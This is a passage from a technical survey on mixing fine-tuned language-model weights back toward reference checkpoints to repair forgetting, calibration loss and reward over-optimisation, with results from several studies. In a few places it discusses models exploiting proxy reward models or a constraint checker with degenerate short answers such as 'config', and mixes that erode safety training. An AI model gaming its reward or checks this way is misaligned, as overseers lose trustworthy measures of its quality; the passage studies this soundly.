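One alternative tested against mixing was replay, which adds some of the original pretraining text to the new training data. OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public, so the researchers could add up to four times as much of it as they had RLHF data. Replay beat mixing on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. They attribute the weaker results to the replayed text, which is well under 1% of the 1.2 trillion tokens the model originally saw and may include too little practice of some skills. Mixing needs no such sample, because the reference weights already contain whatever the model learned from all of its pretraining data.

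Experiments with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, also tested a KL penalty as an alternative to mixing. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting, but mixing gave a much better trade-off between forgetting and reward.

A reward model scored the benefit of RLHF in all these comparisons, but a smaller test used GPT-4 as the judge. Lin and colleagues mixed Zephyr-7B-β, a model tuned with DPO, with the SFT model it started from, using different ratios for different groups of layers. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. With 805 prompts, the 1.2-point rise in win rate is less than one standard error, so the safest reading is that mixing improved reading comprehension a little without visibly harming chat quality.

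Anyone copying Lin and colleagues' settings should be careful with the ratio, because it may be stated for the wrong model. They recommend 0.2, which in their formula is the RLHF model's share (λ = 0.2), and report no loss of reward at that ratio. It would be surprising if a model could drop four fifths of the weight change and keep all of the reward, so 0.2 may be the reference model's share, which would make λ = 0.8.

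### Long context

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a repair used in a released model with 3 billion weights. After pretraining the model, its developers trained it on 100 billion tokens of longer sequences, which extended the text it could handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. They then trained it on 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples, followed by SFT and a variant of DPO. The model improved at maths, coding and chat, but its score dropped on RULER, a benchmark for finding and using information in very long inputs.

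The developers traced the drop to the reasoning stage, two stages before the one they had just finished. The preference data probably contributed, since none of it was longer than 24,000 tokens. The drop looks like plain forgetting, because training had not rewarded worse use of long inputs.

To repair the model, Hugging Face first averaged several preference-trained checkpoints. It then mixed 0.9 of the averaged model with 0.1 of a mid-training checkpoint that was still good at long inputs, which is λ = 0.9 with the mid-training checkpoint as the reference. The mix matched the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and Hugging Face reports that the mix kept its performance across a wide range of other tasks.

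The choice of reference model probably mattered more than the exact λ. Mixing the final model with its SFT checkpoint, the obvious candidate, was very unlikely to work because the reasoning stage had damaged the ability before SFT began. The team had to find out when the ability disappeared and use an earlier checkpoint. Developers can do this only if they keep their intermediate checkpoints, and outsiders can do it only if the developers publish them.

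A 10% share of the old weights was enough, which is a little surprising because λ = 0.9 removes only 19% of the damage in the quadratic model of the previous section. Scores on long inputs may not change that smoothly, since a slight improvement in how well the model locates the right passage could correct many wrong answers. Averaging the preference-trained checkpoints may also have helped.

### Variety of answers

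Dang and colleagues mixed a late SFT checkpoint with an early one from the same run, mostly with λ = 0.5, and raised both pass@1 and pass@k. They also sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem to see what the long training had damaged. As SFT went on, the model increasingly repeated the same sequence of calculations and the same final answer. Extra attempts then help little, because an error in one is likely to appear in most of the others.

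The recovered variety also helped when the system chose a single answer from several attempts. Dang and colleagues made this choice by majority vote or with a separate reward model. On 500 MATH problems, the mixed Gemma model did 5–7% better than the last SFT checkpoint, and the gap widened with more attempts.

They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it for five passes over about 114,000 problems in maths, science and coding, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. This time pass@k never fell, but it rose more slowly after the third pass, while pass@1 kept rising at the same rate. Mixing the final checkpoint with the one from the third pass still improved both scores. A test with 30 problems is weak evidence, but it suggests that mixing can help before any score has visibly dropped.

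Variety is particularly useful if reinforcement learning comes next. Dang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the model chooses among several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, training eventually settles on a single good strategy by chance, because a strategy that the model happens to try more often gets more reinforcement and so becomes more common still. They prove that with a KL penalty, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm keeps the good strategies in their starting proportions if training converges. If 90% of a model's successes come from algebra and 10% from drawing a diagram, the split will still be 90 to 10 after training. Reinforcement learning cannot create variety in this simplified case, so the starting checkpoint has to contain the variety that training with a KL penalty can preserve.

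Using an early SFT checkpoint as the reference probably helped. After one pass through the data, the model already wrote solutions in the required format, so mixing it back in restored variety without losing half of that skill.

### Calibration

Post-training can make a model much more confident without making it more accurate. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured this by comparing base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with their released instruction-tuned versions, so the weight difference covers all of post-training. They mixed each pair at nine values of λ.

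The results for Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights show both what mixing recovers and what it loses. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The last two columns give percentage accuracy on IFEval and on the hardest level of MATH.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy, % | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
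| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 34.8 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | 44.0 | 0.27 | 46.4 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 75.1 | 55.9 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

A calibration error of 0.53 is very large. If all of it is overconfidence, the tuned model was about 93% sure of its answers on average but right only 40% of the time. The halfway mix had half that calibration error and was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either the base model or the tuned model. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a gain of more than four points over the tuned model is much larger than chance would explain. More than half of that gain only restores accuracy that the base model already had.

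Hu and colleagues suggest λ = 0.5 as a simple default, based on results from MMLU-Pro, BBH and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). But on IFEval, the same mix scored 31 points below the tuned model. It kept 47% of the post-training gain on IFEval and 48% of the calibration damage, so it lost about the same share of the gain as it removed of the damage. It did better on MATH, where it kept 68% of the gain.

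A small step back towards the base model gave a much better trade-off for this model. At λ = 0.9 it kept 96% of the IFEval gain and all of the MATH gain, and removed 20% of the calibration damage. The quadratic model predicts almost exactly this, with 99% of the gain and 81% of the damage remaining. It is much less accurate at λ = 0.5, where it predicts that 75% of the gain and 25% of the damage remain. Calibration error rose almost in proportion to λ over most of the range, whereas the quadratic model predicts a slow rise at first.

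Not every model offered such a bargain. The next table shows how the scores changed when Hu and colleagues moved each tuned model a tenth of the way back to its raw base:

| Model | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.64 → 0.53 | 70.4 → 60.8 | 38.1 → 37.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.53 → 0.43 | 77.1 → 76.2 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.48 → 0.34 | 80.6 → 77.6 | 63.1 → 63.1 |
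| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.33 → 0.17 | 41.2 → 26.6 | 21.8 → 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.47 → 0.27 | 58.0 → 48.2 | 37.5 → 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 → 0.28 | 71.4 → 56.8 | 49.0 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 → 0.06 | 73.0 → 39.2 | 19.9 → 15.3 |

(These mixes use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Because the two sets point in almost the same direction, the arc and the line nearly coincide.)

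Calibration improved in all seven models. The two larger Gemma models showed almost no loss in performance, since their drops on IFEval were small enough to be due to chance. The Qwen models lost 10 to 15 points on IFEval and 11 to 13 on MATH, and Llama lost almost half of its IFEval score. Hu and colleagues cite the Llama mix as a success because its BBH accuracy rose slightly and its calibration error on BBH fell from 0.20 to 0.07, but it would presumably not be a success for someone who needs the model to follow instructions.

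Some of the IFEval loss may come from a specific fault in certain mixes rather than a gradual loss of skill. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the straight-line mixes scored 50.1% at λ = 0.5, 32.7% at 0.6 and 56.9% at 0.9, while the spherical mix at 0.6 scored 53.4%. The straight and spherical mixes at 0.6 have nearly the same weights and nearly the same scores on the other tests, so the 20-point gap on IFEval is odd. Perhaps some mixes fail to end their answers properly or mishandle the prompt format. Reading a few dozen answers would help to find out, and such a fault might be easy to fix.

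Mixing in a small amount of the base model also undid much of the safety training. On ToxiGen, a hate speech test, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's safety score was 43.2 for the base and 86.4 after tuning. At λ = 0.9 it was 58.2, so moving a tenth of the way back to the base removed about two thirds of the improvement. Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3. Hu and colleagues argue that mixing adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. That may be reasonable for misuse of open models, but it doesn't address the risk to a company that wants to deploy the mix as a chatbot.

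Mixing also improved some results that depend on a realistic spread of answers. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers to a question. The base model scored 7.7, the tuned model 18.2 and the best mix 20.4. The mix may score highest because post-training improves the model's interpretation of the question but also makes it put nearly all its probability on one answer.

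For calibration alone, temperature scaling is a simpler remedy. It adjusts the confidence of all predictions with a single number. Hu and colleagues correctly object that it needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy, because it never changes which answer ranks first. But a team can apply the temperature only when reading off the model's confidence, which leaves the written answers unchanged and so doesn't harm instruction following or safety. If a team has the labelled examples and only wants trustworthy confidence figures, temperature scaling seems the better choice.

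### Reward at a given KL divergence

The experiments so far looked at abilities that post-training had neglected. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, instead looked at the reward itself, and at how much of it a model can gain for a given KL divergence from its reference. The reference was the Gemma 7B model after SFT. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train two copies of the reference with reinforcement learning on the same prompts in different orders. A KL penalty keeps each copy close to a running average of its own past weights.
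2. Combine the two copies' weight differences into one.
3. Mix the combined model with the reference at several values of λ.
4. Start another round from the mix with λ = 0.3.

The two weight differences were almost at right angles, although the copies had trained on the same prompts. The plain average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only about 71% as long as either, so averaging the copies would already have pulled the model back towards the reference. Ramé and colleagues instead used spherical interpolation in the second step to keep the full length, which left all of the mixing back to the third step.

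As λ fell, the KL divergence dropped proportionally faster than the reward. At any given KL divergence, the mixes had a higher reward than the intermediate training checkpoints, so training to the end and mixing back worked better than stopping early. Longer training gave better mixes even at low KL divergence, if λ was small enough.

But a higher reward for the same KL divergence isn't necessarily an improvement, because Ramé and colleagues used the same reward model to train the copies and score the mixes. It was the largest available to them, so they had no stronger one to act as a gold reward. They acknowledge that a model that has moved far from the reference can exploit their reward model. Mixing could in principle raise only the proxy score, as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

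Side-by-side comparisons with other models suggest that real quality rose somewhat along with the reward. On a scale where "slightly better" counts as 0.5 and "better" as 1, reinforcement learning alone scored 0.07 against the open model Mixtral 8x7B. The full procedure scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, then stopped improving. Because the full procedure also combines two separately trained copies, these scores don't show how much mixing back contributed. The same goes for GSM8K, where the third-round model scored 66.8% and Google's own Gemma 7B release, which had different post-training, scored 55.6%.

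### Recovering from a faulty reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the same kind of interpolation with a gold reward. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model took the place of human judges. This gold model had 7 billion weights, and the proxies trained from it had 70 or 160 million. The language model had 410 million weights, and the original reference was its SFT checkpoint.

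Training went in rounds. In each one, Wolf and colleagues had the current model write pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, used the gold model's preferences to train a new proxy, and ran reinforcement learning against that proxy. The new proxy had seen the latest answers, so it should have been harder to fool. They ran four rounds, in most cases with eight random seeds, and compared three starting points for each new round:

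- the SFT checkpoint, which discards everything from the previous round (λ = 0);
- the model from the end of the previous round (λ = 1);
- a mix of the models from the start and the end of the previous round.

The first round clearly over-optimised the model, and the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Runs that continued from the over-optimised model never fully recovered, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that started from a mix improved steadily on average, but mixing did not repair the seeds that had over-optimised most strongly. Runs that restarted from the SFT checkpoint did best and over-optimised least.

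Part of the explanation may lie in how the mixes add up over several rounds. Each new starting point is

new start = old start + λ × (old end − old start)

If the first round moves the weights 10 units in a harmful direction and λ is 0.5, the second round starts 5 units off. Later mixing undoes only part of what later rounds add, so mixing alone never brings the starting point closer than 5 units to the SFT checkpoint. Only further training with a better proxy can remove the rest, whereas a restart removes all 10 units at once. Wolf and colleagues found that runs starting from mixes did begin at a much higher KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint.

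This is evidence against relying on mixing after strong over-optimisation, but it isn't a direct test of the repair, because the mix was a starting point for more reinforcement learning and the results depend on that training. A trace of a bad habit might be harmless in a finished model and still grow again quickly when training resumes. The restarted models also had an improved proxy to learn from. Mixing might still improve the model of a team that has only one over-optimised model, no better reward and no budget for retraining.

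Runs that started from mixes also did much better with the larger proxy reward model. Wolf and colleagues think these runs might match or overtake the restarted runs after more rounds, but they didn't run enough rounds to check. The models were also very small by current standards, although Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the language model hardly changed how over-optimisation progressed.

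The highest gold scores in the study came from improving the reward with preference data pooled from all four rounds and restarting from the SFT checkpoint. This largely prevented the collapse at high KL divergence, but some over-optimisation remained.

### Neglected abilities and faulty rewards

The evidence that mixing back helps is much better for neglected abilities than for faulty rewards. Long-context ability, variety and calibration all returned at least partly, in models of several families and sizes. The 2026 bird recognition study described in the first section fits this pattern, since its halfway mix gained more than ten points on held-out birds without scoring lower on the target set. Mixing also failed in some cases, including two of the three models in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* and, for anyone who cares mainly about instruction following,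 the Llama result above.

Of the experiments on faulty rewards covered here, only those by Wolf and colleagues used a separate gold score, and in those a full reset worked better than a mix. The gains in *WARP* are encouraging but were measured mostly with the same reward model used in training. The Zephyr test by Lin and colleagues used an independent judge, but nobody had shown that Zephyr was over-optimised.

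None of these experiments isolates RLVR. The released models in the calibration study had been through several kinds of post-training, and mixing them with the raw base partly undid all of them at once. The constraint-trained Tülu model from the second section would suit a direct test, because its reference checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-DPO, is public. A researcher could mix the two at several values of λ, measure constraint satisfaction on IFBench, and have a separate judge rate the answers without seeing the constraints. Mixing would have repaired the model if the ratings recovered and most of the 19-point gain on IFBench remained.

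There is some reason for optimism about that test. If constraint training mainly changes how answers begin, as Wei and colleagues found, mixing in a modest share of the base model might restore the old openings. But answers like "config" satisfied the checker because they were so short, and no λ can keep the higher score without the lower quality if both come from the same change in behaviour.

The table lists the main results. The reference model is the checkpoint that the researchers mixed back towards.

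| Experiment | What training had damaged | Reference model | λ | What came back | Cost on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, OpenLLaMA-3B | Translation, reading, common sense | SFT checkpoint | 0 to 1 | Part of the loss | Some reward, but less than with most other remedies |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | Long context | Mid-training checkpoint | 0.9 | The base model's RULER score | Little or none reported |
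| Dang and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Variety of solutions | Early SFT checkpoint | 0.5 | Most of the lost pass@k | None; pass@1 rose |
| Hu and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | Calibration | Raw base model | 0.5 | About half of the lost calibration, plus 4.2 points on MMLU-Pro | 31 points on IFEval, 13 on MATH |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Calibration | Raw base model | 0.9 | Nearly all of the lost calibration on MMLU-Pro | 34 points on IFEval, 5 on MATH |
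| Bird-recognition study | Accuracy on held-out birds | Base model | 0.5 | From 71.6 to 82.3 | None; 91.5 against 91.1, in one run |
| Ramé and colleagues, Gemma 7B | Closeness to the reference | SFT checkpoint | 0.1 to 0.8 | Lower KL divergence | Some reward, but less than with early stopping |
| Wolf and colleagues, 410-million-weight model | True quality under a faulty reward | Start of the previous round | Between 0 and 1 | Steady gains on average, but no rescue of the worst runs | Lower gold scores than after a restart from SFT |

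## Choosing how much to mix and which weights to move

No single value of λ suits every model. In the calibration study, moving a tenth of the way back to the raw base lowered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's IFEval score by about one point and Llama's by 34. A team has to build and test several mixes, and how it chooses among them affects both which model it gets and how much it can trust the winning score.

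### A selection procedure

1. Divide the test questions at random into a development set and a final test. Keep questions about the same passage, or from the same template, on the same side.
2. Write down the selection rule, including how many points of target score the team is willing to lose.
3. Score mixes from λ = 0 to about 1.2 on the development set, in steps of 0.2, then add finer steps where the scores change fastest. (The range goes past 1 because some models still improve a little there.)
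4. Apply the rule.
5. Score the chosen mix, the tuned model and the reference model once on the final test.

Suppose a sweep gives these development scores:

| λ | Target benchmark | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 50 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 68 | 69 |
| 0.6 | 74 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 62 |
| 1 (tuned) | 80 | 57 |
| 1.2 | 81 | 48 |

Four reasonable-sounding rules pick four different models:

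- The highest target score is at λ = 1.2, where the held-out score is nine points below even the tuned model's.
- The highest average of the two columns is at λ = 0.6.
- The highest held-out score with a loss of at most 3 points on the target is at λ = 0.8.
- The highest target score with a loss of at most 2 points on the held-out tests, compared with the reference, is at λ = 0.4.

Choosing by the average treats a point on one test as worth a point on the other. If the target counts double, the choice moves from 0.6 to 0.8. A limit on the loss is easier to defend, because a team can usually say how large a loss it would accept. But allowing a loss of 6 target points instead of 3 moves the choice from 0.8 to 0.6. The team should set the limit before anyone sees the table, because afterwards someone can find a sensible argument for almost any row.

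For an over-optimised model, the second column should be an independent rating of the answers to the target benchmark's own prompts. The limit on how far the target score may fall should also be looser, because part of that score came from exploiting the measure. If a third of a 19-point gain came from answers like "config", a real repair has to lower the score by about 6 points, which a 3-point limit would rule out.

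### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing λ by its score on a benchmark optimises for that benchmark again. This optimisation is mild because there are only a handful of models to choose from, but it still favours anything that raises the score, including luck.

Suppose two mixes are equally accurate, and each score is the true accuracy plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The higher score overstates the true accuracy by about 0.56s on average, which is half the average gap of about 1.13s between the two scores. The excess grows with the number of equally accurate mixes, to 1.35s for seven, 1.54s for ten and 2.5s for a hundred.

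On 500 questions with an accuracy of 70%, s is about 2 points, so the best of seven mixes would look 2.8 points better than it is if their errors were independent. The excess is smaller for a sweep over λ, because neighbouring mixes get mostly the same questions wrong. If the errors of any two mixes have a correlation of 0.8, the shared part doesn't affect which mix scores highest. The remaining part has a standard deviation of s × √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.9 points, so the excess is about 1.2 points. A team could still report a gain of that size over the tuned model when no mix is better than it. If one mix really is much better than the others, luck has less influence on the choice and the excess is smaller.

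The final test corrects this because its errors did not affect which mix won. The winner's score on it still has sampling error, but is as likely to be too low as too high. The correction works only once, because if the team tries another λ after a disappointing result, the final test has become part of the selection.

If the measure itself may be faulty, the final test needs a different grader as well as different questions.

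### A separate ratio for each block of layers

Each layer of a language model can be mixed with the base model in a different proportion. Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into three blocks and mixed one block at a time with the checkpoint from before RLHF. Mixing only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and performance on language tasks. They argue that early layers hold general features, such as representations of words, which are useful for both, so the mix can draw on two versions of those features.

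Their method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each of K blocks its own coefficient and holds the average fixed:

maximise the mix's expected reward, subject to (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K) / K = λ

With three blocks and λ = 0.6, for example, the search might change the coefficients from 0.6 each to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, which also average 0.6. Without the constraint, it would probably push every coefficient towards 1, since training had raised the tuned model's reward. The constraint limits forgetting only crudely, because mixes with the same average coefficient may not forget equally.

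Maximising the reward directly would take another round of reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues instead have the tuned model answer a set of prompts, then search for the coefficients that make those answers most probable under the mixed model. This step needs prompts but no labels or held-out tests.

Separate coefficients gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than a single λ, both for the simple form of RLHF in the main experiments and for DPO. The GPT-4 comparison with Zephyr doesn't show this, because it compared the mix only with the tuned model. Nine blocks also beat a single λ, but they were not better than three. With the same average coefficient, they gave a higher reward but lower reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. We would also expect it from the argument about selection, since each extra coefficient is another way to raise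 the reward while worsening something the objective leaves out.

The shortcut is better for repairing forgetting than over-optimisation, because it treats the tuned model's answers as ideal. If the tuned model replies "config", the search will favour coefficients that preserve that reply.

The experiments also make it less clear which model the published ratios refer to. In the trials with unequal ratios, the input block always had or shared the highest ratio. If the ratio is the tuned model's share, as in the published formula, the block that gained most from mixing back was never moved further towards the reference model than the others. The choice of ratios would make more sense if they were the reference model's share.

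### Deleting the weak part of the weight difference

A finer approach divides the change within each layer. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers and scaled by a strength called its singular value. A coordinated change to many weights appears as a few strong patterns, while random changes spread over thousands of weak ones.

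Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, assume that the strong patterns in the weight difference carry the new skill. The rest, in their view, is noise that builds up from training on small random batches and that damages other abilities. For each matrix, their method works as follows:

1. Subtract the reference weights from the tuned weights and decompose the result into patterns.
2. Find the median singular value and multiply it by a constant that depends on the matrix's shape, which is about 2.86 for a square matrix.
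3. Delete every pattern weaker than this threshold.
4. Add the remaining patterns to the reference weights.

The threshold comes from random matrix theory. In a large square matrix of pure noise, the strongest pattern is only about 2.5 times as strong as the median one, so a pattern well above that is unlikely to be noise. The exact constant minimises the expected squared error in recovering a signal made of a few patterns. In one matrix of a Llama model, only 30 of 3,072 patterns exceeded the threshold. The method needs no data or tuning, and it took at most three minutes on one GPU for the models in the study.

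The reference models were Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both already instruction-trained. Abro and Tahir gave each of them SFT on seven tasks, such as medical exam questions and pronoun puzzles, which made 14 pairs of model and task. They then ran nine held-out tests on each pair. Of the 126 held-out scores, 30 had dropped by at least 3 points and 55 had risen by at least 3. They compared their method with a plain mix at λ = 0.5:

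| Measure, % | Spectral method | Plain mix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of held-out losses recovered | 80.9 | 76.3 |
| Share of held-out gains kept | 73.1 | 55.8 |
| Share of target score kept | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Unaffected tests that stayed undamaged | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Combined score | 83.3 | 76.4 |

Most of the advantage comes from keeping the gains in held-out scores that fine-tuning happened to produce. The advantage also depends on the model. On a simpler score that balances held-out and target results, the spectral method won six of the seven Qwen pairs and tied the other. On the seven Llama pairs, the plain mix won four, lost one and tied two.

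The comparison is a little unfair to plain mixing, because Abro and Tahir fixed λ at 0.5 and never tuned it. A higher λ would probably have kept more of the gains. They did check whether their spectral method wins simply by keeping a different amount of the change. For two of the pairs, they adjusted its threshold, aiming to make the remaining weight difference half as long as the original, as it is at λ = 0.5. The spectral method's combined score was still 14 to 18 points higher than plain mixing's. In the Qwen model trained on pronoun puzzles, it kept nearly all of a large gain on HellaSwag, a common-sense test (87.1%, against 60.9% for the plain mix and 50.6% for the reference). But it recovered less of the loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, scoring 75.3% against the plain mix's 81.7%.

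The largest loss was in the Qwen model trained on medical questions, whose GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The spectral method brought it back to 81.6% and the plain mix to 85.9%, and neither lowered the medical score. The damaged model could still solve 26% of a set of competition problems, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could parse, rather than forgotten arithmetic.

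Reporting the share of the target score that each method keeps also makes both methods look better than they are, because it includes points the reference model already had. SFT raised Llama's score on ReClor, a logical reading test, from 48.6% to 68.0%. The spectral method left it at 60.4%, which is 89% of the SFT score but only 61% of the gain. The plain mix kept 68% of the gain.

Training the Qwen model on pronoun puzzles also lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 81.0%, and the spectral method brought it back up to 94.5%. In the calibration study, moving the weights back towards the reference model had removed safety training, but the reference there was a raw base model that had never had any. Abro and Tahir didn't measure how plain mixing affects safety, so it may have worked just as well.

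They trained each pair only once, and always by SFT on correct labels. A faulty reward pushes a model consistently in the same direction, so it should leave strong patterns, which this method keeps. The method may therefore be a poor repair for a model that has learned to flatter users or pad its answers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Reweighting the weak part instead

Deleting the weak patterns can also do harm. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, tried it on CLIP image classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the five shifted sets, even when the remaining patterns accounted for 95% of the weight difference's squared length. But on 20 smaller image tasks, keeping just 5% of the patterns preserved nearly all the accuracy. Perhaps narrow training changes a model in a few strong directions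 and broader training in many weak ones. Abro and Tahir used fairly narrow tasks, and they accept that their method can fail when the useful change is spread across many directions.

A model soup is an average of the weights of many fine-tuned models, often dozens. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues wanted similar benefits from a single one. Their method, MonoSoup, splits each matrix of the weight difference into a strong part and a weak part, at a point that depends on how evenly the strengths are spread. It then gives each part its own coefficient:

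λ_weak = ρ + (1 − ρ) × c

λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak

c is the length of the weak part divided by the length of the whole difference, and ρ is the square of the ratio between the strength of the strongest pattern in the weak part and that of the strongest pattern overall. If c = 0.3 and ρ = 0.04, the method keeps about 33% of the weak part and 67% of the strong part. It keeps a larger share of the weak part when that part makes up more of the whole difference. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the method always moves the model some way back towards the reference. It needs no data, and it took 83 seconds on a model with 14 billion weights.

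The comparison with a single λ used four of 70 publicly released CLIP models. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the five shifted sets. The last column shows a version of MonoSoup that is manually set to put the patterns that make up 80% of the squared length into the strong part.

| Fine-tuned model | No repair | Best single λ | MonoSoup, automatic | MonoSoup, manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
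| Best on shifted sets | 50.7 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Worst on shifted sets | 36.7 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 44.2 |
| Best on ImageNet | 48.0 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 38.6 | 45.8 | 45.2 | 46.5 |

The automatic version did slightly worse than the best single λ in all four rows, while the manual version beat that λ in three. But Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose the best λ using the same shifted sets they report, so its scores are somewhat inflated, though probably not by much because the sets are large. Choosing λ only for the shifted sets also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where the automatic version was up to 1.6 points better for three of the four models. So MonoSoup comes close to a well-chosen λ without any labelled examples, which is useful for a team that has none.

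The evidence from language models is more limited. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B in three ways on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The automatic version improved all three models on all five tests, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. It has no setting to select, so selection can't explain the gains, but sampling error could explain many of them individually. They didn't test one λ for the whole model here, so the gains could come simply from moving the weights back towards the base model.

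### Mixing the outputs instead of the weights

Another option is to leave both models' weights unchanged and combine their predictions. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that one way of doing this gives exactly the model that training with a different KL penalty would have produced.

For a given prompt, let Q(y) be the reference model's probability for an answer y, P(y) the tuned model's, and r(y) the reward. Training with a penalty of strength β maximises

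Σ P(y) × [r(y) − β log P(y) + β log Q(y)]

Define a new distribution, P_β(y) = Q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it in turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(P ‖ P_β)

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible tuned model is therefore P_β. Taking logarithms,

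log P_β(y) = log Q(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Now blend the log-probabilities of the two models, with a share λ from the tuned one:

λ log P_β(y) + (1 − λ) log Q(y) = log Q(y) + λ r(y)/β − λ log Z

This is the same formula with β/λ in place of β, apart from the constant, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A blend with λ = 0.5 is therefore the model that training with twice the penalty would have given, and λ = 2 corresponds to half the penalty. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the tuned model favours the first answer by 9 to 1. The blend at λ = 0.5 favours it by √9 to 1, or 3 to 1, so its probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

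Rescaling probabilities over all possible answers is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply the blend one token at a time. Both models score every possible next token. The method adds λ times the tuned model's scores to 1 − λ times the reference model's, converts the sums to probabilities and draws a token. This only approximates the formula for whole answers. The derivation also assumes that training used a KL penalty and reached its optimum. If training used no penalty, as in some 2026 recipes, the blend can still be applied, but it can't be interpreted as changing β.

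Blending doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because both models have to run for every token, but it lets λ change from one request to the next without requiring a new model. Liu and colleagues also tried mixing the weights instead to save time and memory, which worked but performed worse.

To check the approximation, they retrained models with different penalties and compared them with blends. In a small test, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length fell within a set range. Blends and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. The summaries got worse as the length reward rose, so this was also a small case of over-optimisation. In a larger test on summaries of Reddit posts, a language-model judge compared answers to 1,000 prompts, and the win rates of blends and retrained models generally agreed for λ between 0.5 and 10.

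This suggests that a team can sweep λ with blends, choose a value on development data, and then retrain once with a penalty of β/λ. The retrained model runs at normal speed, and the team needs one extra training run instead of one for each penalty it wanted to try.

The derivation also suggests that if blending is equivalent to a stronger KL penalty, it has the same weaknesses. Blending a constraint-trained model with its reference would probably remove most of the gain along with the damage, as a stronger penalty did for Yoon and colleagues. This argument doesn't necessarily apply to weight mixing, which exactly matches the token-by-token blend only when training has changed just the model's last layer.

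## Extrapolating beyond the tuned model

Extrapolation, which sets λ above 1, helps if training stopped short of the best point on the line through the reference and tuned weights, whereas mixing back helps if training went past it. Each ability has its own best point, so extrapolation can improve one ability of a model while interpolation improves another. For example, chat quality may still be improving at λ = 1 while translation has been getting worse since λ = 0.

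### The argument for going further

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, proposed extrapolation for preference-trained models and called it ExPO. They had noticed that a mix of an SFT model and the DPO or RLHF model trained from it usually earned a reward somewhere between the two. Perhaps, they reasoned, the tuned model is itself such a mix, of the reference model and a better model that nobody has trained. If the tuned model lies two thirds of the way to this better model, λ = 1.5 reaches it. Their formula is

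new weights = tuned weights + α × (tuned weights − reference weights)

which is the usual mixing formula with λ = 1 + α.

Whether the better model exists depends on the slope of quality at the tuned model. Let Q be the true quality of a set of weights and D the weight difference. For a small step,

Q(tuned + αD) ≈ Q(tuned) + α × ∇Q(tuned)·D

Here ∇Q is the gradient of quality, and its dot product with D is the slope of quality along the line. A small step forward improves the model if the slope is positive and makes it worse if the slope is negative.

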